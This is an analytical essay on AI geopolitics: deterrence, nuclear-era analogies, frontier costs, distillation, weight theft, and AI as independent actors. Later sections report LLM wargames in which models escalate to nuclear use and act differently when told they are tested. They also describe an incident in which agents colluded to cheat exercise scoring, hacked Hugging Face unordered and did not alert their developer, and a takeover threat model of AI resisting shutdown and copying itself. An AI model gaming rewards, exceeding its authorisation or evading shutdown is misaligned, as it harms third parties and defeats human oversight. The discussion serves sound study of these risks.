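Mueller groups the ways a country can prevent attacks on its AI projects into three strategies: protecting the projects so that attacks are likely to fail, threatening to punish attackers, and reassuring rivals so that they have less reason to attack. He considers punishment well suited to deterring open attacks, especially on countries with strong conventional and nuclear forces, but much less suited to deterring attacks that the culprit can deny, such as hacking, quiet sabotage or the murder of a researcher.

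A simple comparison shows why. An attack is worth making if

sG > k + aP,

where s is its chance of success, G is what the attacker would gain, k is the cost of trying, a is the chance that the victim correctly identifies and punishes the attacker, and P is the harm that punishment would do. Let G be 100, k be 1, P be 200 and s be 0.5.

| Attack | Expected gain, sG | Expected cost, k + aP | Result |
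|---|---|---|---|
| Open missile strike, a = 1 | 50 | 201 | deterred |
| Deniable sabotage, a = 0.2 | 50 | 41 | goes ahead |
| Deniable sabotage of a better-protected project, s = 0.3 | 30 | 41 | deterred |

In the second row, the punishment is as severe as in the first, but the attacker will probably avoid it. Better protection then restores deterrence even if attribution does not improve. This is deterrence by denial, which works against A, B and C alike and avoids the risk of punishing an innocent country.

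Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. If the deniable attack in the table gained the attacker only 30, its expected gain would be 15, and the threat of punishment would be enough to deter it. The worst case is an attack that is easy to deny and does lasting harm, such as a subtle change to a model's training that its developers do not notice for months.

Nobody would expect a nuclear response to an unexplained fault in a data centre. Mueller and his RAND colleagues warn that if the victim retaliated by damaging the attacker's own AI projects, which may seem proportionate, an attacker that was losing the race might happily accept the exchange. The country with the weaker project gives up less when each side loses a year's work.

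Besides dispersing and hardening their data centres, developers can conceal them, intercept attacks and keep spare capacity in allied countries. But a project has many weak points, and an attacker needs to exploit only one. Denial also depends on attackers having something to lose. If the victim has no chance of identifying the attacker, a cyberattack that takes few resources and could bring a large gain is worth trying even when it will probably fail.

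Mueller considers better attribution "unequivocally desirable" because it supports threats of punishment without making rivals feel less secure. But in a model by Baliga and colleagues, some improvements can weaken deterrence, for example by revealing attacks that the victim cannot confidently blame on anyone. The most helpful improvements let a victim tell its suspects apart.

Reassurance does not depend on attribution, since a country that feels safe has less reason to attack. Mueller suggests reassuring rivals through technical cooperation and greater openness about AI projects. However, a country with three worried rivals would have to reassure all of them, and openness can show a saboteur where to strike. Developers have to pay for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and private companies may resist the expense.

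## Who can join the contest, and who can drop out?

During the Cold War, a country that wanted nuclear weapons faced years of expensive work that its rivals could usually see, and few countries finished it. Today anyone can download an AI model that is a few months behind the best, but only a handful of companies can build the best one. The number of AI powers will depend largely on how much advantage a lead of a few months gives.

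### What kept the nuclear club small

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 1980 only eight had built any, including Israel and South Africa, which kept theirs secret.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb was getting the fissile material. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, so a country must either concentrate it in large enrichment plants or use reactors to make plutonium. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent more than four-fifths of its money on producing fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the project's total cost at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Expense on this scale did not stop a determined government, even a poor one. China was among the poorest countries in the world when it decided to build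 a bomb in 1955, and it tested one nine years later.

Building nuclear weapons took years and needed large buildings, so other governments often had time to interfere. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, both put pressure on South Africa, and it abandoned the site. In the same decade the United States was able to make Taiwan and South Korea stop their weapons programmes because both relied on American protection.

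The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promised not to acquire one and to accept inspections of its nuclear material. In return, members could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Some 140 countries had joined by 1990. It is hard to say how much the treaty achieved, because the countries that most wanted a bomb stayed out of it. China did not join until 1992, and none of the four countries that acquired nuclear weapons after China and before 1991 was a member when it built its first.

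| Country | First weapon | Why it did not become a fourth member of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | about 1967 | It never admitted having nuclear weapons, meant them for its own region, and relied on American arms |
| India | tested in 1974 | It had no usable nuclear force for more than a decade afterwards, and had signed a friendship treaty with Moscow in 1971 |
| South Africa | 1979 | It built only six bombs, had no long-range missiles, and dismantled its arsenal by 1991 |
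| Pakistan | mid- to late 1980s | It directed its programme at India |

Britain and France had tested weapons in 1952 and 1960, but both were American allies that Moscow had little hope of winning over.

China belonged to the triangle despite its comparatively small arsenal. Kristensen and Norris estimate in *How many nuclear weapons exist on earth?* that countries have built some 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 per cent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. That leaves fewer than 4,000 for all other countries, including China. China mattered because it could change sides and because, by the mid-1970s, it kept about a quarter of the Soviet army's divisions busy on its border. None of the countries that acquired nuclear weapons later could do as much to either superpower.

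### The member that disappeared

The Cold War triangle kept the same three players until December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up while it still had the world's largest nuclear stockpile. Its weapons had protected it from invasion, but they could not fix a failing economy or stop republics from leaving. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations, but it had about half the Soviet population, and its economy shrank by roughly two-fifths during the 1990s. The United States and China no longer needed each other's help against the Soviet Union.

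The break-up also nearly created three more nuclear powers. About 1,900 long-range warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Kazakhstan had around 1,400, and Belarus had 81 mobile missiles. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and by the end of 1996 the three countries had sent all the warheads to Russia in exchange for aid and security assurances.

The players stayed the same for the two decades of the triangle, which helped governments negotiate treaties that took years. But no government could have counted on that. The Soviet state ended only four months after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991.

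The commitment problem gives a declining country a reason to fight, yet Soviet leaders did not start a war to prevent their country's decline. Nuclear weapons probably made the decline easier to accept. They made a war hopeless, and they made weakness less dangerous, since nobody was going to invade a country that could still destroy its enemies' cities. An AI power that fell behind would have this protection only if it also had nuclear weapons.

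### Four ways to get a powerful model

#### Training one

The most expensive training run of a decade ago cost less than a million dollars. Today's most expensive run costs hundreds of millions, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI predicted in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. In that study, hardware accounted for about half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, staff for most of the rest, and energy for no more than 6 per cent.

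The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending before going public. Epoch AI found that final runs took less than half of what each spent on research compute, as they did at a third company it examined. Much of the rest goes on experiments, so a newcomer that budgeted only for the final run would run out of money before reaching it.

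The leading companies spend far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the company would spend slightly more in a year than the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens.

A country that had paid for a bomb could keep it for decades at moderate expense, but staying at the AI frontier requires new spending every year, and so far the amount has kept rising. Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling annually, and another year at that rate would take it to $160 billion, roughly twice Britain's defence budget. Companies also need revenue to keep up, and China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

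#### Copying a rival's answers

Distillation is much cheaper. A developer trains its own model on a better model's answers to its questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

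Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way. A token is a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. At $25 per million tokens, about the price of a leading model's output at the time, they would have cost $2.5 million.

It is harder to say how much a developer gains by copying. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively estimates, from evidence it describes as patchy, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several times over. If the saving is threefold, a tenfold disadvantage becomes a 3.3-fold one, which is still large. Smaller copies are also less capable. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent, while a copy with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up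 a model's weights) scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

American and Chinese accounts differ over how far Chinese progress depends on copying. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation had become ordinary industrial practice (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip*, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. People familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The White House has also said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking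 ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

Recent events give each side some support. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Z.ai had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November. It missed the date partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But that month Z.ai released a model with 750 billion parameters, and it says a new design lets the model perform as well as others about three or four times its size.

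A company can also defeat distillation completely by keeping its best model to itself. Rivals would then have no answers to copy.

#### Downloading one

Open-weight models are free, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A British government institute puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These averages may understate the lag, because *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot practise on.

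Even so, the models are good enough to do useful work and real harm. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 read security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, it turned those fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

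But running a large model takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). If each parameter takes up half a byte, the model fills 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 H100 chips. A criminal gang could rent that many, but using AI across a whole economy or army would take many more. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. A country with 1 per cent of that memory could therefore run at most about 1.7 million, even if it had downloaded the same model as its rivals.

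A country that relies on downloaded models also depends on others continuing to publish them. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, has wavered in its support, and Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to their country's most capable future models.

#### Stealing one

No one has a reliable estimate of what it would cost to steal a frontier model's weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to do it and graded attackers by their resources, from an amateur with about $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion. Even the largest budget is about what Anthropic spends on compute in ten days.

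Once inside, a thief could transfer a 1.4-terabyte file in about three hours over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take thirteen days, which would give guards a reasonable chance of noticing.

### Two powers, one, or many?

AI hardware is concentrated in a few countries and companies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute that companies have installed since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 per cent is in China, and the other 18 per cent is elsewhere. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Training is even more concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all the compute used to train the frontier models charted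 in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

Electricity is a further barrier for small countries. Four one-gigawatt data centres running all year would use about as much electricity as Denmark. China has spare electricity, but its supply of chips is fragile. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if the company cannot buy foreign memory chips.

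China has also rented a lot of compute abroad, and an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of it. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. If capabilities double every four months, a model falls behind by a factor of 2.8 in six months and by a factor of 8 in a year. China could drop out of the first rank in this way without a collapse like the Soviet Union's.

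But the cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling fast. If today's most expensive training run costs $400 million and better algorithms halve the cost of matching it every eight months, a developer could match today's best model in three years for $18 million, even without cheaper chips. A frontier run would by then cost about $3 billion if frontier costs keep rising as they have since GPT-4. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

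The number of AI powers depends on what countries want AI to do. If designing a dangerous pathogen takes a certain level of ability, every country will eventually reach it, and so will many smaller groups. If AI matters mainly for defeating a rival's AI, cheap access to older models will not make anyone a power. An old nuclear bomb is still a powerful weapon, but the difficulty of making fissile material has kept the number of nuclear powers small. The need for chips limits the number of AI powers less effectively, because ordinary businesses also want chips and because a model, unlike a bomb, can be copied.

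### Who could be the third AI power?

Dittmer's test was whether a player is free to change sides and important enough for that to matter. No third country is likely to pass that test on the strength of its compute alone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, Europe 5 per cent, and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent. The American share would then be 69 per cent, or 4.6 times China's. If all of Europe sided with China, the United States would still have 3.5 times their combined compute. If every other country joined them, it would still have 2.2 times as much.

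China also had a tiny share of the world's warheads in 1972, so it is fairer to ask what else a country could offer or withhold.

| Candidate | What it could offer or withhold | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes | It has 27 governments, and most belong to NATO |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chips | It needs American protection against China |
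| Japan and South Korea | Chipmaking materials and memory chips | Both rely on American alliances |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Money, energy and sites for data centres | They need American permission to buy the best chips |
| India | Engineers, a huge market, nuclear weapons and a habit of non-alignment | It has little compute and no frontier model |
| Russia | Nuclear weapons and skilled hackers | It has no leading AI company |

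No country currently meets both halves of Dittmer's test. The places whose defection would hurt most are the least free to defect, and India, which is the freest, has little AI capability to shift. The European Union would come closest if its governments could act together, because China cannot make the most advanced chips in quantity without ASML's machines. Even then, the United States could retaliate, since those machines contain American parts.

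### Companies as players

Private firms helped build the first atomic bombs, and DuPont ran the reactors that made the plutonium. But the Army owned the plants, and a 1946 law gave the government ownership of all fissile material in the country. In AI, companies own the models, and the government is mostly a customer and a regulator.

Some of these companies already make choices that look like foreign policy. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In a Modern War Institute article, Iskander Rehman worries that in a crisis a company might refuse to share an important technology with its government, or might hack a foreign competitor and start an unwanted conflict. A government that does not know what its companies have built would also find it hard to negotiate limits on it.

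Rehman points out that states have faced armed or powerful private organisations before, including the medieval orders of knights, the mercenary companies of Renaissance Italy and the East India Company. States tolerated some, co-opted or absorbed others, and destroyed a few. The King of France had the Knights Templar arrested in 1307, and the order was gone within five years. Britain took much longer to deal with the East India Company, whose army was larger than the British army by the early nineteenth century. Parliament began to supervise the company's politics in 1784, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a rebellion. If these cases are any guide, a government can usually win such a contest but may take decades to decide to act, and AI companies could change the balance of power well before then.

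War speeds up the decision. Rehman recalls that President Lincoln took control of the telegraphs and requisitioned railways during the Civil War, and that the government ran American merchant shipping in the Second World War. He thinks a president might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI companies support the armed forces in a conflict with China. But when President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him give them back. AI laboratories are also harder to requisition than ships because their researchers can resign.

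In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to direct Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, in peacetime. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. They then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, and Anthropic went to court. The government could punish the company by refusing to buy from it, but this did not give the armed forces the unrestricted lawful use they had asked for.

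Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked for more government control of a different kind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, which in four years went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs and place evaluators inside laboratories. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

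Such a law would let Washington slow its companies down, which is easier than telling them what to build. It would also affect who can compete. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep others out. Rivals abroad might also gain. If work stopped completely during each wait, three waits of about 70 days would use up America's average seven-month lead over China. In practice much of the work would continue, but the risk of losing some of that lead is why supporters of a slowdown would want China to accept one too.

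China's government has more informal power over its companies, yet it also consults them. Officials have been talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since June 2026 about limiting foreign access to advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. In October the commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Beijing evidently wants to keep some of its best AI technology at home without giving up foreign customers.

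A company is unlikely to become an AI power by itself, because it has no army and its data centres stand on some government's territory. But it may act on its own or refuse to cooperate with its government, so rivals cannot assume that it will do what that government has promised. Deterrence is also weaker because the United States has never said whether it would treat an attack on a private laboratory as an attack on the country. Rehman thinks the United States should name some laboratories as off limits. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whom he cites, suggest that companies give the government early access to their models and that the government, in return, share intelligence about foreign threats and provide sites with enough electricity.

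### Groups without territory

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that the greatest danger from AGI may be that it gives individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. States have explored chemical and biological weapons for a century but have seldom used them against one another, which Fearon attributes to fear of retaliation, international agreements, and the difficulty of keeping their own populations from getting sick. The first two have little effect on a small group, and some groups would not care about the third.

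The risk also grows with the number of actors. During the Cold War, three governments had to be restrained, and each had a great deal to lose. Fearon remarks that if everyone could make and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one person in 8 billion would try. If only one in a hundred million wanted to, that would be 80 people. If 100 groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63 per cent.

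The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what has held such groups back so far. It had money, trained scientists and a nerve gas factory, but it tried and failed to use anthrax. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar group with AI to do far worse, because AI could guide it through design, materials and dispersal. Fearon is somewhat more cautious, because making an agent is only the first step, and a group that tries to produce and spread it on a large scale is easier to detect. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove this obstacle, but experts disagree about whether anyone could deliberately design an effective one.

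Threats of punishment do little to deter a group without territory, because it has no cities or bases to lose. Its members can scatter, and some may want to die. Retaliation may fall mainly on people who live near the group. AI also makes an attack cheaper to try and more likely to succeed.

Some groups do have something to lose, such as leaders, money or popular support, and a government can threaten the states that help them. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to terrorists. The threat was plausible because few countries could have supplied such weapons or material. A similar threat would be much harder to apply to an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have downloaded it, and they can remove its safeguards without the publisher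 knowing who they are.

The remaining option is to make attacks harder. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and having AI companies refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that sell DNA check orders for known pathogens. Open models trail closed ones by six or seven months, which gives computer security teams a chance to find and repair flaws with the better models first. This can help protect browsers, which update often, but may not help power stations and waterworks, which sometimes run the same software for decades. Defending against biological attacks is harder still, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

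Fearon sees some hope because no government wants such weapons in private hands. Washington and Moscow drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, and the United States and China might cooperate against AI-assisted terrorism for similar reasons. He expects this cooperation to be extremely difficult because the same models have many profitable uses. A government could give up selling bomb-grade uranium with little harm to its economy, but a ban on publishing capable models would hurt companies that both countries want to succeed.

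## Could AI systems act as parties in their own right?

Cold War governments only had to predict what other governments would do with their nuclear weapons, because a warhead has no aims and doesn't choose its own actions. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and may take some that its owner doesn't want. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to one American company hacked another without being ordered to. No AI is known to have bargained with a state or fought one on its own behalf, but governments may have to prepare for that before it happens.

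AI could become more than a weapon in three ways, and each breaks a different assumption behind the strategic triangle.

| Case | What the AI does | Assumption that fails | Nearest Cold War precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | Carries out orders faster than leaders can follow | Leaders decide | Perimeter, the Soviet system that could pass on a launch order |
| Disobedient | Departs from its orders while a state still owns it | States control their weapons | The Soviet officers in Cuba who shot down an American U-2 in October 1962 without Moscow's permission |
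| Independent | Pursues its own aims beyond anyone's control | All players are states | None |

Even in the Cold War, leaders did not make every decision, and states did not always control their weapons. By most accounts, Lin Biao's October 1969 alert went out to China's forces before Mao approved it. But Lin and the officers in Cuba were people their governments could question or dismiss, and they had as much to lose from a nuclear war as anyone else.

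### Orders at machine speed

Delegating decisions to AI systems can be dangerous even if every system works as instructed. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the main American share index to about 9 per cent below its previous close, and much of the loss was recovered within minutes. The programs were following their owners' instructions, but nobody had wanted the result, and regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too far, but rival armed forces have no shared institution that could halt an exchange of attacks. If two countries let AI systems respond to each other's cyberattacks, the fighting could go through many rounds before either leader heard about it.

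*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The assurances also do not cover cyberattacks or conventional forces, and a leader who makes the final decision may still rely on an AI's account of what the enemy is doing. The way models judge a crisis therefore matters even if no model can launch anything.

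### Language models in wargames

Researchers study this by asking language models to play national leaders in a crisis. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models this way. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

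In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test, in which three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. Tactical weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, and strategic ones against the enemy's homeland.

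| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out war was much rarer. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of those without one. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options.

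The newest re-test, League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), had different results. It gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, and did so again in a second version where Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

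Panda and Reddie had blamed the models' training data, which contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the objective matters more, but acknowledge that a few runs of each version are not enough to be sure. Their players could also propose any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list.

Jensen and colleagues used far more data and a much simpler task. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent.

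These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because they are measured per decision rather than per game. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any of the eight models, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 45 per cent of games.

The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because the two countries have different nuclear policies. The language a model reasons in can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend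 Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 21, but it fell to 7 when the question began with a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. The chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. A government that tests its military AI openly may therefore see more cautious advice than it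 will get in a crisis.

It is harder to say whether the models are more warlike than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action more than real life does. But Payne cites an earlier comparison with national-security experts that found the models significantly more aggressive. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames run by language models should not inform planning or crisis response unless somebody can audit the case for their safety. One danger is that a model may both choose a country's move and decide its outcome.

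The wargames are better evidence of how instructions affect an AI's behavior than of its fixed character. If a change of objective, deadline or wording can turn a cautious model warlike, a government cannot predict how a rival's AI will behave just by testing a copy of the same model. It would also need to know the rival's instructions, which are likely to be among its most closely guarded secrets.

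### Agents that left their task

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a well-documented case of AI agents departing from their orders on a large scale. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had set its agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises were automatically scored.

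The agents were surprisingly organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed work on to others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies was outside their task, but most carried on. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. Even so, Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) says the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long.

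The agents were trying to get passing scores, not power, and their target was another American company, so the incident is weak evidence that AI would try to dominate people or start a war. But a large group of agents did plan and carry out a multi-day attack that their owner had not ordered. A government's promise not to attack its rivals is less reliable if it cannot guarantee how its own agents will behave. Threatening that government does not deter the agents themselves, but it is still useful because it gives the government a reason to control them better.

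The number of agents makes the problem worse. If a country's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and one in a million led to an unauthorised attack, the government would have to explain ten attacks every day.

Bad conduct may also spread from one agent to another. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and that agents with many different tasks then worked together on ways to cheat that would help them all. Axios quotes one agent that recognised the hacking was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

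This is a problem for any plan to have AI agents check one another. Suppose that three agents must each approve an attack, and each wrongly approves one 2 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about once in 125,000 cases. If the second and third agents instead each copy a mistaken approval half the time, all three will be wrong about once in 200. However, the Hugging Face agents were trying to cheat on exercises, not deciding whether to use force. They also all belonged to one company, so the incident doesn't show whether misconduct would spread between the agents of rival countries, which might treat each other's behaviour as a threat instead of an example.

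### Losing control altogether

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries a risk that earlier arms races did not. In any arms race a country may fall behind or provoke a war, but in this one it may also build something that nobody can control.

1. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want. Many different goals can produce that behaviour, so good results in training do not reveal which goal the AI has acquired.
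2. Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. An AI with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to seek them and to prevent people from switching it off.
3. An AI far more capable than people could probably succeed, by copying itself across the internet or by persuading people to help it.
4. Racing makes all this more likely, because it takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and favours developers who skip precautions.

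The Hugging Face agents are evidence that AI can pursue a reward in ways its developers never intended. There is no comparable evidence that an AI could overpower its makers, since superintelligence does not exist yet. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. James Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define something assumed to be beyond our power to conceive. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as was true of viruses before modern medicine.

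Katzke and Futerman avoid estimating the probability. They argue that if superintelligence could defeat any army, as supporters of a race believe, it could also defeat the army of the country that built it. They add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control would be highest.

This risk has a partial Cold War counterpart in biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A contagious germ could have done far more harm, including to the country that grew it. Unlike a germ, a superintelligence might be able to study the people trying to stop it and change its plans in response. Governments would then have to treat it more like an opponent than an accident.

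### What would it take to deter an AI?

To deter an AI, a government would have to make a believable threat against something the AI valued. It would also have to promise not to carry out the threat if the AI complied, because an AI that expected punishment either way would have no reason to hold back.

Threatening to switch an AI off may not be enough to deter it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents recruited others to end their own runs because this would give the group information. Threatening one agent has little effect if others will keep pursuing the same goal.

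An AI that could copy its own weights would benefit from the same arithmetic that helped to protect Chinese missiles. Even if a government had a 99 per cent chance of finding each hidden copy, independently of the others, at least one copy out of 1,000 would almost certainly survive. But a surviving copy would still need chips to run on, so the government might do better to threaten the AI's compute.

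An AI might also doubt the threat. Frontier models can often recognise tests, and a model that had been through thousands might mistake a real warning for another test. A government that depended on the AI to run its power grid might hesitate to switch it off, and the AI might be able to predict this. Payne found that threats in his games led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. But his models were playing human leaders, and how they responded to threats against imaginary countries may be a poor guide to how a model would respond to a threat against itself.

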